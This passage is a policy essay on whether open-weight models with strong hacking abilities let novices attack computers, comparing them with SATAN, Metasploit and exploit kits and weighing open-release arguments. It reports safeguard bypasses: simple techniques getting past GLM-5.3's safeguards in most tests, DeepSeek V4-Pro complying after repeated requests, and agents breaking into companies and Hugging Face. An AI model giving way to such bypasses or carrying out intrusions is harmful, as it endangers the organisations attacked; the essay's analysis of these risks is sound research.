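Real targets can be easier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and left the AI to find exposed services, write exploits and collect data. The hacker also edited a CV on the hijacked server used for the attacks, which revealed their name and location to investigators. Uren thinks that by June an open model running on a local computer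 could have done the same work. This is one of the clearest cases of AI making up for a lack of skill, although someone who already controlled a hijacked server was not a complete beginner.

Models can also help with some non-technical work. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to adapt open models to run long romance and investment frauds with little supervision. But criminals would still need money mules.

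Models also change how quickly attackers' tools go out of date. An exploit kit lost its value as people installed patches, unless its author kept adding exploits. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, about as much as renting Blackhole for two months. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a web page containing the exploit, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But a model that can replace exploits as they expire makes it less likely that a rise in attacks will fade like the earlier bursts.

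Novices could get help with earlier tools, but they had to find it or pay for it. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use tools created a second market for setup help, which later developed into complete services. AI agents can deal with many failures on their own. According to Martin, the NCSC says the new frameworks learn instantly from their mistakes. But when GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's test, a novice could hardly have told it what to do next.

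Running a model costs more than running Metasploit, which works on an ordinary computer. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, expensive Nvidia chips made for data centres. In April 2026 Nathan Lambert estimated that a much larger model, possibly the size of Anthropic's Mythos, would need about 100 such chips and cost around $10,000 a day (Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*).

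Most novices would therefore rent access, which is much cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, compared with $85 for the closed models. But a company that rents out access can monitor and ban customers, so cautious attackers will want their own hardware, which may soon become affordable. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. The finding concerns general ability, but if it also holds for hacking, new users will arrive over many months as costs fall, instead of all at once.

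Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open models are harder to control because developers can neither recall nor update them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nobody could recall Mirai's code either, but when police closed Blackhole and the booters, their customers at least had to find a replacement. Police could close a service that rents open models to criminals, but customers with their own copies could carry on.

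Safeguards do not last either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, notes that users can bypass safeguards with further training or carefully worded prompts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI only had to repeat the request a few times to get it to comply.

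Earlier tools had almost no safeguards, so safeguards distinguish closed models from open ones more than they distinguish AI from Metasploit. That difference is also smaller than it looks, since the two closed models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions with the hacker in Addis Ababa, who claimed to be doing authorised security tests. Saxe thinks the records that closed developers keep are a stronger deterrent, because investigators can use them to reconstruct what an attacker did.

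Open models are also more useful to defenders than earlier tools were. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that they used the open model GLM-5.2 instead and reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. If defenders stop more attacks, fewer attackers will make enough money to continue, but that takes time. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature.

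The differences in range, upkeep and help matter most because they affect the points where novices used to get stuck. They make the history a poor guide to how many people could eventually attack, but a better guide to how fast those people will start, since they still have to hear about a model, pay to run it and find some use for the access they gain.

### Is SATAN a good precedent for Mythos?

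In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws and build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Pessimists Archive responded with its comparison to SATAN, in a post sponsored by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation.

The post compares the restrictions on Mythos with the controlled distribution that Donn Parker wanted for SATAN. Dan Farmer mocked Parker for believing that powerful tools must stay, "like magic swords", with "the computer gods", and the post applies the same phrase to Mythos. It also mentions two differences: Mythos can fix the flaws it finds, and every administrator could get SATAN. The post leaves open whether things are different this time.

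Well-informed people expected SATAN to cause a disaster that did not happen, which is a reason to be cautious about expert predictions. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if novices had Mythos, because SATAN only reported known weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that an attack requires both finding a weakness and developing an exploit for it. Mythos Preview could do both, and it scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure exploit development. Metasploit is a closer precedent because people could use it to break into computers, but they had to wait for someone else to write each exploit.

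Farmer and Venema released SATAN to everyone, while Anthropic withheld Mythos, so GLM-5.3 is a better counterpart to SATAN. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert wrote that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. Lambert expected more incidents, but through an acceleration rather than a sudden jump.

By 30 October Lambert still mostly held the original view but admitted to being nervous about it. Researchers had disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities that month, which people were calling "Black October", and reports of hacks had increased. More disclosures do not necessarily mean more attackers, since defenders also use AI to find flaws. But a month or two is too short to judge the effect of a tool that may take years to spread.

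### How much warning does the gap give?

Open models usually reach a given level of hacking ability some months after the best closed models. During that time, defenders can see what open models are likely to be able to do and may be able to use the closed models to prepare. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates the gap for GLM-5.2, as does AISI. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimate it for GLM-5.2's successor, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from several tests.

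| Source | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Specific hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the warning time seems to have shortened. Lee and Barry used different tests from AISI, so their estimate does not show that the gap has since widened.

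The average gap is also a poor guide after a sudden advance. If open models stay six to seven months behind the trend, they will take 13 or 14 months to match a model that was seven months ahead of the trend. An open equivalent of Mythos Preview would then arrive in May or June 2027. Fasano and colleagues think the wait was much shorter, and treat GLM-5.3 as a sign that models with similar abilities have already arrived.

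The answer depends partly on the skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares models' scores from Z.ai's own tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. On exploiting well-protected software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4% on the exploit test two months earlier, so open models can also advance suddenly.

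Six or seven months is enough to fix many flaws, but not all of them. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day of its release, and an open model able to find the same flaw comes out 200 days later. If the software maker takes 90 days to issue a patch, users have 110 days to install it. If they install it at a constant rate, taking 53 days on average as in Kenna's study, the share still exposed after *t* days is

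e^(−*t*/53)

which is about 13% after 110 days. If the closed model takes 60 days to find the flaw, users have only 50 days, and 39% will still be exposed.

Project Glasswing's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders must still fix the flaws they find, and attackers can use each published fix to work out where to look, as the Firefox exploits demonstrate.

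Most organisations cannot find new flaws in the software they buy, but they can install old patches, remove forgotten accounts and close log-in pages that don't need to be on the Internet. The NCSC found no new weaknesses in the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, so these steps are probably the best use of an organisation's time, and they don't require access to any AI model. But many administrators left known flaws unpatched long after SATAN came out.

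The gap does not help predict attacks that use closed models, like those from Addis Ababa. It also measures what models can do rather than how many people use them, so the number of attackers may start to rise well after an open model catches up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes the gap as a reason not to fight over open models yet. Its author, Scott Alexander, expects governments to act quickly after the first serious harm, and thinks damage from hacking would be limited enough for them to wait until then. He may be right about the politics, but a ban at that point would stop only later models, and attackers would still have the model that caused the harm.

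### Should developers release capable models openly?

One group asks how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which compares open models with closed models and with existing technology such as search engines. Without such a comparison, critics can blame a model for attacks that a novice could have made with Metasploit. Recent versions of the argument include Lambert's view that an open Mythos would have sped up existing trends and Nvidia's statement, quoted by Axios, that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems".

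This is a sensible test, and up to mid-2026 the forum evidence suggested that novices gained little from AI that ready-made scripts did not already offer. But the result depends on which earlier date or model is used for comparison. Suppose five models come out, and each lets 15% more people attack than the one before. Each adds little to the existing risk, but together they double the number of attackers (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Researchers therefore need to compare each new model with a fixed date as well as with the previous model.

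Others favour open release. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by Microsoft, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. The letter admits that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of them sell chips, computing services or products that use open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

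Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for their case. Closed developers could meet some of the same need by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but small organisations might struggle to qualify, and some victims do not want to send sensitive data to another company. Saxe and Uren support wide access for a different reason. They think attackers will get capable models whatever anyone does (Uren calls trying to prevent this "an unwinnable battle"), so governments and companies should concentrate on helping defenders.

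A third group would withhold models above some level of ability, at least until they have passed safety tests. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) opposes a ban on open models as a category but calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that defenders will always come out ahead, citing biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than an attack. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit commercially if open rivals faced delays. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August that open models that nearly match the best closed ones at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", although OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights. Lambert, who generally supports open models, accepted in April that release might become morally doubtful beyond some level of hacking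 ability.

Delaying a model's release gives defenders time and, unlike a ban, still lets everyone have the model eventually. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the average speed Kenna measured, organisations would install only about 23% of available patches in two weeks. A delay of several months would help much more, but only if the other leading developers also waited, because attackers can use whichever capable model comes out first.
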